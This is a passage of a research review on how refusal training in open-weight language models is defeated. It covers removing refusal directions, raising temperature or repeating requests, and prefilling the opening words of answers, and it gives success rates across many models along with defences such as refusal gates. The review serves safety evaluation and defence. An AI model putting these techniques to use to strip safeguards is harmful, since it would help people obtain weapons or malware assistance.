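Other abilities changed little. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They also consider every measure they used flawed, so the small changes don't rule out damage that the tests missed.

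### One direction or several

Later work suggests that a single direction can control refusal without being the whole mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction in the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This would explain why the original comparison might mix harmfulness with refusal.

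Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations also controlled refusal. These combinations form a region they call a cone. The effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, although it stayed more reliable in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

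Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. They found several directions that nearly met this standard, each with less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together worked better than removing the original direction alone.

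This is good evidence for more than one route to refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues note a limitation. Every search used the same target answers, which they had generated using the original direction. The directions may therefore be less distinct than they appear, and there may be others that the search could not find.

Joad and colleagues asked whether models refuse in different ways for different reasons. They collected 11 groups of prompts, including requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for these groups typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

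Yet adding almost any of these directions had much the same effect on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B model. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the differences were mainly in wording. For example, one direction produced refusals emphasising that the model wasn't human, while another produced refusals citing the law. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that all the groups share, plus more specialised features that affect style.

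Their removal results are harder to interpret. Removing a direction built from all 11 groups stopped 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing the direction from their main safety group stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% in the same test, even though they also state that removing it makes safety refusals collapse. The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the large effects Arditi and colleagues found, so the advantage of a mixed direction may depend on the choice of prompts and layers.

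The number of directions may not matter to someone who wants to remove refusals, as long as manipulating one direction stops most of them. It probably matters more to a developer, because training that protects one direction could leave other ways to remove refusals.

### How the two findings fit together

The position and the direction describe different stages of the same process. Arditi and colleagues found their direction in the activations just before the answer, and these activations determine the probabilities of the answer's first token. The direction therefore most immediately affects the opening, where the chat and base models differ most. The opening then influences the rest of the answer, as it did when the base models continued a fixed refusal phrase.

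Pretraining may supply much of this mechanism. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Refusal training may therefore mainly strengthen an existing pattern and make it start at the right moment.

Fixing the opening of the answer skips the first stage of this process, and removing the direction alters it. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction at every token of the answer, so their experiments don't show that it matters only at the start.

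The user's prompt can also reduce activity along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took a string of text that made Qwen 1.8B comply and added it to 128 harmful instructions. Activity along the direction fell to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Parts of the network that normally drew on the harmful instruction now drew mostly on the added string. This test covered one small model and one string, but Xie and colleagues also found lower activity along the direction with jailbreak prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures the same direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on multiple-choice questions and links a restriction on the output, a forced answer format, to weaker refusal.

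Although the two weaknesses are connected, a defence has to deal with both. Xie and colleagues report that fixing the opening or removing the direction still defeated existing defences, including some of the strongest.

### Whether the findings hold for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, so whether it refuses can be settled well before the answer's first token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models: Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

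They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Fixing the chain would make little difference if the model had decided whether to refuse before it began reasoning. Fixing it reduced the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.212 to 0.108 for the Llama-based DeepSeek model, and from 0.045 to 0.003 for gpt-oss-20b. Five answers can vary less than 25 by chance alone, so the fifteenfold drop for gpt-oss-20b is stronger evidence that the chain affects the answer than the halving for the DeepSeek model.

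Yamaguchi and colleagues regenerated the rest of the text from successive sentences in the chain to find where the outcome was determined. They used 32 prompts per model for which different chains had led to different outcomes. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the other DeepSeek model. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually.

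Refusal can therefore remain shallow in a reasoning model, depending on the opening of the chain of thought instead of the opening of the answer, but it doesn't have to. The models may differ because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety rules, while DeepSeek documents no safety training specific to its small models. But the models also differ in size, and the 32 prompts were deliberately unusual cases.

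The refusal direction carried over more clearly. Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought, and removed each in turn. The table shows refusal rates on 487 harmful or borderline prompts, where an average score below 0.4 counts as a refusal.

| Model | Unaltered | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
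| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Removal was less complete than it appears from these figures. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, the average scores for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b after removal were only about 0.5 to 0.6. The two directions also had little in common, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

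Removal also did more damage than in the earlier chat models. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% relative to the unaltered model. When the researchers removed the prompt direction from gpt-oss-20b, about 40% of its chains of thought on the 24 prompts never finished, compared with 2.4% before. The harder tests may explain part of the difference from the earlier models, since a small disturbance at each token can build up over a long chain of reasoning. All four models date from 2025 and the largest has about 20 billion parameters, so the remaining resistance and the loss of ability may not carry over to the larger open-weight models of 2026.

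## Experiments that change sampling settings or repeat the request

A user who runs an open-weight model can get different answers without changing its weights, by adjusting the sampling settings or repeating the request. A well-known 2023 experiment of this kind made refusal training look almost worthless. Later experiments mostly find a small effect on any single answer, but a large one when the user repeats the request many times.

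### The 2023 experiment

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023, published in 2024) tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families. They reported that varying only the sampling settings raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0% to more than 95%.

In the Princeton SysML work that Chouldechova and colleagues later examined, each request had 392 chances across 49 settings to get a harmful answer. If each answer independently had a 0.76% chance of being harmful, the success rate would be 95%.

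The experiment is good evidence that a user could often get a harmful answer from these models. It is weaker evidence that changing the settings helped, because a user who sampled 392 answers at one ordinary setting might have succeeded nearly as often.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues gave a Llama 2 chat model further safety training on answers sampled under many different settings. This lowered the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 95% to 69%.

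### How temperature and repetition combine

Suppose that an answer can start in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance, and that the refusal's logit is 5 points higher. The numbers are invented and the model is much simpler than a real one. The softmax formula then reduces to

P(compliant start) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 / T)).

The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for repeated independent attempts.

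| Temperature | One attempt | At least one in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 79.4% |

In this example, one attempt at a temperature of 2 is about as likely to avoid a refusal as 12 attempts at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding gives a refusal every time the user repeats the request.

A harmful answer also needs coherent text after the compliant start, and temperature affects each later token. Suppose the model chooses each of the next 100 tokens from two options, a sensible token and a nonsensical one whose logit is 5 points lower. At a temperature of 1, all 100 tokens are sensible 51% of the time, compared with 0.04% at a temperature of 2. In this example, doubling the temperature therefore makes compliant starts 11 times more common but coherent compliant answers about 120 times rarer.

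Shortening the list of candidate tokens can prevent the nonsense, but it can also preserve the refusal. With top-p set to 0.9, the program would drop both the nonsensical token and the compliant start at both temperatures, since the refusal alone has a probability above 0.9. A higher temperature doesn't necessarily make a real model more harmful, and any increase in harm may reverse once the text starts to break down.

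### Changed settings on later models

Changing the temperature within the ordinary range often has little effect on the share of individual answers that are harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen warns that this may reflect less coherent answers rather than firmer refusals.

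*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that, on one measure, the share of unsafe answers from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% at temperatures from 0 to 1. It rose to 8.3% at a higher temperature, then fell to 5.7% at the highest. There, a separate measure of how many harmful requests the model fulfilled dropped to zero because the output had degenerated.

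In *Code Red!* (2025), an optimisation program searched for the combination of temperature, top-k, top-p and repetition penalty that made each of ten models as harmful as possible on programming tasks. After ten rounds, the settings had made little difference. Ten rounds is a short search. More importantly, the program looked for one combination that raised a model's overall rate of harmful answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiment counted a request as a success if it worked under any of their settings.

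Random variation can also hide or exaggerate an effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on groups of five models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The higher temperature tended to produce more harmful answers, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one model from each group might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on models based on Mistral.

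The effect looks stronger in reasoning models. *SafeChain* (2025) counted a request as safe only if all of several answers to it were safe. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, the share of requests counted as safe fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-k and top-p made no significant difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that temperature had the largest effect, in two small models with extra safety training. A long chain of thought gives temperature more tokens to act on, which may explain the stronger effect, but neither experiment isolated that cause.

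Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, ran the most direct test on recent models. For each of seven models, they took the requests it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at higher temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether an answer was still a refusal, and a separate check removed garbled text. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the answers were still coherent refusals.

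The table shows how often at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal. The last column gives the results with a refusal gate, a remedy the team proposes.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with refusal gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
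| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

These rates don't measure harmful answers, because the test requests include harmless ones that models sometimes refuse by mistake, and an answer can avoid refusing without giving harmful help. The rows also aren't a fair ranking, because the team used different rules for shortening the candidate list with different models. Under its recommended settings, Llama 3.1 8B produced garbled text in 99.97% of answers at a temperature of 2, so the team gave it another rule that kept its text coherent. Still, all seven models lost more refusals at the higher temperature, and the newer ones show no obvious advantage over Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024.

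The lost refusals were also concentrated on certain requests. At a temperature of 1, about 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were no longer coherent refusals. If every request carried the same risk, sampling ten answers per request would produce at least one failure for 43% of requests, but the actual figure was 17.2%. Garbled text may account for part of the gap, since the 5.5% includes it and the 17.2% does not. Larsen found a similar concentration in Llama 3.1 8B, which was by far the least consistent on 112 requests about copyright and complied with them 45.9% of the time. It was most consistent on 15 requests about self-harm.

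The refusal gate starts a greedy answer first. If the opening matches a known refusal, the gate completes and returns that answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and samples normally. The gate raised the share of preserved refusals at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% and typically added 2% to 4% to the time taken for requests the model doesn't refuse. A company that hosts a model could use the gate to offer high temperatures without losing many refusals, but someone running the model at home could leave it out, as they could the logit adjustment that Bach and colleagues tested.

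### Why average scores move so little

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, offer an explanation for the small effect on single answers. They measure a model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens it has at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole answer, which measures its uncertainty, and N is its length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2.

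In tests, training a base model to be an assistant typically cut its branching factor (the effective number of plausible next tokens) by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of an answer, it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. When a model has so few plausible alternatives, changing the sampling settings has little effect on its output.

Yang and colleagues checked this on a set of science and mathematics questions, using four combinations of temperature and top-p. They compared each model's score at the default combination with its score at the most random one. Llama 3 70B Instruct lost 3.3% of its default score, while its base model lost 18.6%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 19.8%, and its base model lost 31.5%. They describe the typical loss for assistant models as less than 10%, but the 8B assistant model lost more than that, so smaller models may be less stable.

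Yang and colleagues didn't test refusals, and there is good reason to doubt that their finding applies to refusals, because very unlikely tokens add almost nothing to the branching factor. In the invented example with two possible starts, the factor for the first choice is only 1.04 at a temperature of 1, yet a user who tries 20 times has a 12.6% chance of getting at least one compliant start. A knowledge test takes one answer per question, so one bad answer in every 150 lowers the score by less than a percentage point, but someone looking for a harmful answer can keep that one and discard the other 149.

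A low branching factor can therefore explain why the average rate of harmful answers barely changes with the sampling settings, but it doesn't mean that the model will keep refusing when a request is repeated.

### What a single answer misses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much repeating a request can, by itself, change the results. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models without jailbreak wording. For each request, they took one greedy answer and then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

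| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeating a request can change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once the team had sampled 1,000 answers per request.

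With so many answers, even a very accurate judge could count some refusals as successes. OLMo 3's low figure of 17.9% limits how often this can have happened, because an error rate of about one refusal in 50,000 would be enough to produce all of it. If the error rate was similar for the other models, most of the increase for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B was real. But the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others, and millions of answers are too many to check by hand.

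Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stochastic CHAOS* that single greedy runs understate the risk of rare unsafe answers. They also explain that greedy runs aren't perfectly repeatable because small rounding differences in parallel calculations can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. When Larsen ran each request five times with greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

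Larsen also found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B got the same label as the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time. This comparison is useful for judging a model's usual behaviour but is a poor test for rare failures, because a request that gets one harmful answer in 20 still counts as a refusal by majority vote.

### Estimating rare harmful answers

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues adapted a statistical method called importance sampling. It has four steps:

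1. Make a less safe version of the model, in this case by partly removing its refusal direction.
2. Draw answers from that version, which gives harmful ones much more often.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers drawn.

In symbols, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to request x is

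(1/k) × Σᵢ hᵢ × P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x),

where k is the number of answers, P is the original model, Q is the less safe version, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge considers answer yᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 500 answers from it would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. If the less safe version gives a harmful answer one time in five, 500 of its answers should include about 100 harmful ones. If each of these is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate for the original model is 100 / (2,000 × 500), or 1 in 10,000.

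The method can miss part of the risk if the original model can give harmful answers that the less safe version cannot. To prevent this, Angell and colleagues can blend the two models' probabilities. They can also have the less safe version write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, which makes the estimates less variable. This second option is a form of prefilling in which another model writes the opening.

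The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Much smaller probabilities are harder to verify because 10,000 ordinary answers will usually contain no harmful ones. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with any practical amount of ordinary sampling.

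Rewording a request slightly could matter more than repeating it thousands of times. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful paraphrase. The 28% figure isn't typical, since it is the highest of 25 estimates. Still, a low chance of a harmful answer to one wording doesn't establish that a model will refuse the same request in other words.

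If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a user needs 10,000 attempts on average to get one. The 115 plain requests that Struppek and colleagues used as a baseline would have only about a 1% chance of producing one. A hosted model's provider might block the account long before the user succeeds, but someone with an open-weight model can leave it running overnight. Another model can separate the harmful answers from the refusals, though the user may not know enough to tell which harmful answers are correct.

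## Experiments that set the opening words of the answer

Repeating a request until the model complies can take thousands of attempts. Prefilling is quicker because the user writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. In February 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published what it describes as the largest study of prefilling so far. In that study, Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers from all 50 open-weight models they tested, although a few recent reasoning models resisted much better than the others.

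### What prefilling changes

If x is the request and ŷ₁ … ŷₖ are the k tokens that the user has fixed, the first token that the model supplies comes from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ).

A prefilling experiment therefore estimates the probability of a harmful continuation, the second factor in the earlier calculation. The estimate applies only to the openings tested, because a model that refuses after one opening may comply after another.

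*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (2023) was an early demonstration that setting the opening words of an answer could bypass safety training in open-weight models. In *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding* (2024), Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that intervening directly in later token choices could also make four open-weight models produce undesired content. Most studies of prefilling before 2026 tested only a few models and a few kinds of opening, so they could not show whether newer models had become more resistant.

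### The design of the FAR.AI study

The 50 models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. The newest were released in 2025. The team ran most of them with their default sampling settings, so the results don't depend on unusual temperatures.

The main test used 179 requests from *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a set designed to avoid two weaknesses of older sets. Older sets include some requests that a developer might reasonably allow, such as requests for medical advice, and others that have legitimate uses, so a small change in wording can make them harmless. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest categories of request that a model should always refuse. They chose biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code, then had Claude write requests whose answers would be useful only for causing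 harm.

For each request, Struppek and colleagues prepared 115 openings, with five variants of each of 23 kinds. Another language model wrote most of them. Two judge models assessed the answers without seeing the openings, so the openings themselves could not count as harmful output. One judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone cause harm, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a success. The other, Qwen3Guard 8B, gave a yes-or-no verdict.

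Let s(r, a, v) be 1 if both judges accept the answer to request r with variant v of opening kind a, and 0 otherwise. With n requests, the study's two measures are

Best kind = maxₐ (1/n) × Σᵣ maxᵥ s(r, a, v)

Any kind = (1/n) × Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ s(r, a, v)

The first figure is the success rate of the most effective kind of opening, with five attempts per request. The second is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 openings worked. Suppose one kind of opening works on three of four requests, and another works only on the fourth. The first figure would be 75% and the second 100%.

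Neither measure gives the chance that a single prefilled answer is harmful. If each of five answers independently had a 37% chance of being harmful, the best-kind score would be about 90% (1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.9).

The 115 plain attempts at each request provide a baseline for both measures. The any-kind baseline is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. For the best-kind baseline, the team split the 115 answers into 23 groups of five and took the highest-scoring group.

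### Results on recent models

The table shows the six models that Struppek and colleagues highlight. The figures for gpt-oss-120b come from a test that left its reasoning stage empty.

| Model | Best kind: no opening | Best kind: with opening | Any kind: no opening | Any kind: with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
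| gpt-oss-120b | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

Because the baseline had the same number of attempts, repetition can't explain the difference. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in ten after 115 plain attempts, but to more than nine in ten after five attempts with the most effective kind of opening. DeepSeek-R1's harmful-answer rate rose less because the model rarely refused to begin with.

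Differences of a few points between models mean little, because with 179 requests, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about four points either way. But Qwen3-Next Thinking differs clearly from the others on both measures, while Qwen3-Next Instruct does not.

Apart from tests that left the gpt-oss models' reasoning in use, the lowest any-kind figure in the main tests was 69.8%, for the smallest Qwen3-2507 Thinking model. On a second set of 313 requests about subjects such as disinformation, fraud and violence, the six models in the table scored between 79.6% and 96.5% with openings, so the vulnerability isn't limited to requests about weapons and malicious code.

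Of the 50 models tested, 13 are base models, which have had no refusal training, so the evidence about refusals is narrower than the total suggests. Without any opening, the base models gave harmful answers to between 70% and 98% of requests within 115 attempts. They are still useful as a control, because any gain from an opening can't come from overcoming refusal training. For the base version of Qwen3 14B, the best kind of opening raised the success rate from 33.5% to 89.4%. Base models often continue a request without answering it, so part of this gain probably came from getting the model to start an answer. That effect can explain little of the gain for a model such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which already answers requests in normal use and usually refuses harmful ones.

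### Model size

Larger models were not generally more resistant to prefilling. In the Llama 3.1 Instruct family, larger models seemed to refuse plain harmful requests more often, but size made almost no difference once the user supplied the opening words of the answer.

| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Any kind: no opening | Any kind: with opening | Best kind: with opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 93.3% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
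| 70 billion | 81.0% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| 405 billion | 67.0% | 97.2% | 91.1% |

Most models score close to 100% on the any-kind measure, which leaves little room to detect an effect of size. The best-kind measure leaves more room, but it also barely changes with size here. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the any-kind rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Three models from one family can't establish that larger models are weaker, but these results give no reason to expect safety from scale alone.

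The plain-request figures for the Llama models need caution. Struppek and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 80.5% of the second set of 313 requests within 115 attempts. Angell and colleagues, who also used 313 requests, got harmful answers to only 74.0% from the same model with 10,000 attempts at each. Extra attempts can't lower this rate, so a difference in the two teams' requests, judges or set-ups must explain the gap.

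### When the model returns to a refusal

The results don't support the simplest form of the shallow-alignment account, which predicts that almost any compliant opening should be enough. Openings that expressed only general agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six recent models, even with five variants for each request. The three most effective kinds averaged between 67% and 74%.

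Recent models can therefore often return to a refusal, or at least avoid giving useful help, after a compliant start, but this depends heavily on what the opening contains. Their safety training seems to extend past the first few tokens without covering every way an answer might begin. The same kind of opening could also succeed against one model and fail against another, so a developer who tests only a few openings could easily conclude that a model is resistant when the test missed the openings that work.

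The study doesn't show whether an opening works because it appears in the answer or because its wording would persuade the model anywhere. To separate these effects, the team would have needed to put the same text in the user's message, and it reports no such comparison. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who runs the model, but matters more to a developer deciding whether to train the model to recover from its own bad openings or to resist misleading text in general.

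Other work also finds large differences between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with openings of 5 to 25 tokens and found an average success rate of 49.6%. A new training method lowered this to 21.7%, but Llama 3 8B still complied with more than 83% of the requests. *J-Anchor* (2026) instead proposes detecting signs of harmfulness and refusal inside the model before the opening and using them to restore refusals during generation. Like the refusal gate, this protects a model only if the user doesn't control the generation loop.

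### Openings in a reasoning model

A reasoning model has two places where a user can set the opening. If r is the chain of thought and a is the final answer, then

P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) × P(a | x, r).

The user can set the start of the reasoning r and let the model finish it, which gives the model the rest of r in which to reconsider. If the user instead skips the reasoning and sets the start of the answer a, the model has to recover within the answer.

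In the main tests, Struppek and colleagues placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. When this worked on the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful material was typically almost entirely in the chain of thought, and the final answer often refused. They still counted these cases as successes. They inspected some of the reasoning by hand and found that the harmful parts were usually well organised, often as a list of steps or working code.

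This rule makes sense for open-weight models because the person running one can read everything it generates, but it would be misleading for an app that shows only the final answer. The success rates aren't directly comparable with those from studies that judge only final answers, and the team doesn't report how often the final answers were harmful.

The baseline tests suggest that the rule makes a large difference. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful output for 83.2% of plain requests within 115 attempts, compared with 14.0% when the team skipped the reasoning stage. For Qwen3 32B, the rates were 65.9% and 8.9%. These models probably wrote harmful details while thinking about requests they would have refused in their final answers. Reasoning may also have led them to comply more often, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

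OpenAI's gpt-oss models show the opposite pattern. The table gives any-kind rates for both sizes.

| Model | Reasoning in use: no opening | Reasoning in use: opening in the reasoning | Reasoning left empty: no opening | Reasoning left empty: opening in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% | 100% |

When the opening was in the reasoning stage, gpt-oss-120b usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused. Leaving that stage empty, without supplying any opening, raised the rate from 0.6% to 29.6%. Much of the model's resistance therefore seems to depend on reasoning before it answers. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that whether gpt-oss-20b refuses is determined gradually during its reasoning.

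The jump from 25% to 100% is harder to attribute to one cause because the team both removed the reasoning and moved the opening from the reasoning to the final answer. The column without an opening shows that removing the reasoning matters, but the table doesn't show how much moving the opening adds.

The team also got past gpt-oss-120b's resistance without emptying the reasoning stage, using an opening written specifically for that model that succeeded on 92.2% of requests. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the success rate was 32.4% with the best general kind of opening, 54.8% with a tailored one, and 83.8% when the team also cut the reasoning short. The team says it did little to refine these tailored openings. Resistance to a fixed list of general openings is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist someone who has studied it.

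### What prefilling costs in ability

An answer that doesn't refuse may still be worse than the model's normal work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives this loss a name and a definition:

Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Normal accuracy here is the model's accuracy before anyone trained or instructed it to refuse the test questions. The measure counts only answers where the jailbreak succeeded, so it separates answer quality from the refusal rate.

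Struppek and colleagues made a related measurement by prefilling answers to harmless questions with known solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2%. With the reasoning stage empty, almost every kind of opening lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three kinds most effective at producing harmful answers lowered it by 17.4 to 37.7 points, so the model still solved 58% to 79% of the problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell by an average of 14.8 points from 70.3%.

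Most of the loss probably comes from the missing reasoning rather than the opening. The two Qwen3-Next models scored about as well as usual on the mathematics problems with most kinds of opening, except those that disrupted the text. The tailored opening for gpt-oss-120b, which kept the reasoning stage, lowered its scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general openings. Length is a poor guide to quality, but the ability scores also suggest that the model performs better when it keeps the reasoning stage.

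Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in hosted Claude models. Prompt-based jailbreaks reduced performance more on reasoning than on recall, and they affected stronger models less. A developer therefore can't rely on jailbroken models being too impaired to cause harm, especially on questions that mainly require knowledge.

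### Comparison with abliterated models

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with abliteration, which removes refusal directions from a model. They sent each request five times to existing abliterated versions of three models, without prefilling the answer.

| Model | Best kind of opening, 5 attempts | Any kind of opening, 115 attempts | Abliterated, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
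| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 87.2% | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning empty when prefilled | 90.5% | 100% | 98.3% |

The team describes the abliterated models' results as roughly equal to those for all the openings together, but the openings had 115 attempts and the abliterated models only five. With equal numbers of attempts, abliteration did better for all three models, and by a wide margin for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling has the advantage of needing no altered copy of the model, though altered copies of all three were already available to download.

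The team also used GPT-5.2 to compare the most helpful harmful answer from each approach for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b. For the Qwen3-Next models, it chose the abliterated answer in 85.8% (Instruct) and 92.2% (Thinking) of cases. A tailored opening improved the prefilled answers from Qwen3-Next Thinking, but GPT-5.2 still chose them in only 28.5% of the comparisons.

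These comparisons favour prefilling because the team could choose its best prefilled answer from many more candidates. The selection also gave priority to longer answers. The Qwen3-Next results are therefore stronger evidence that abliteration preserves quality than the gpt-oss result is for prefilling. The results may also depend on the particular edit, since different people made the abliterated copies with different versions of the method.

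### How much the judges could distort the results

Every success rate in the study depends on automated judges. Struppek and colleagues checked some answers by hand and report a small number of errors in both directions, but give no error rates. For the most resistant models, these any-kind and best-kind rates vary greatly with the choice of judge.

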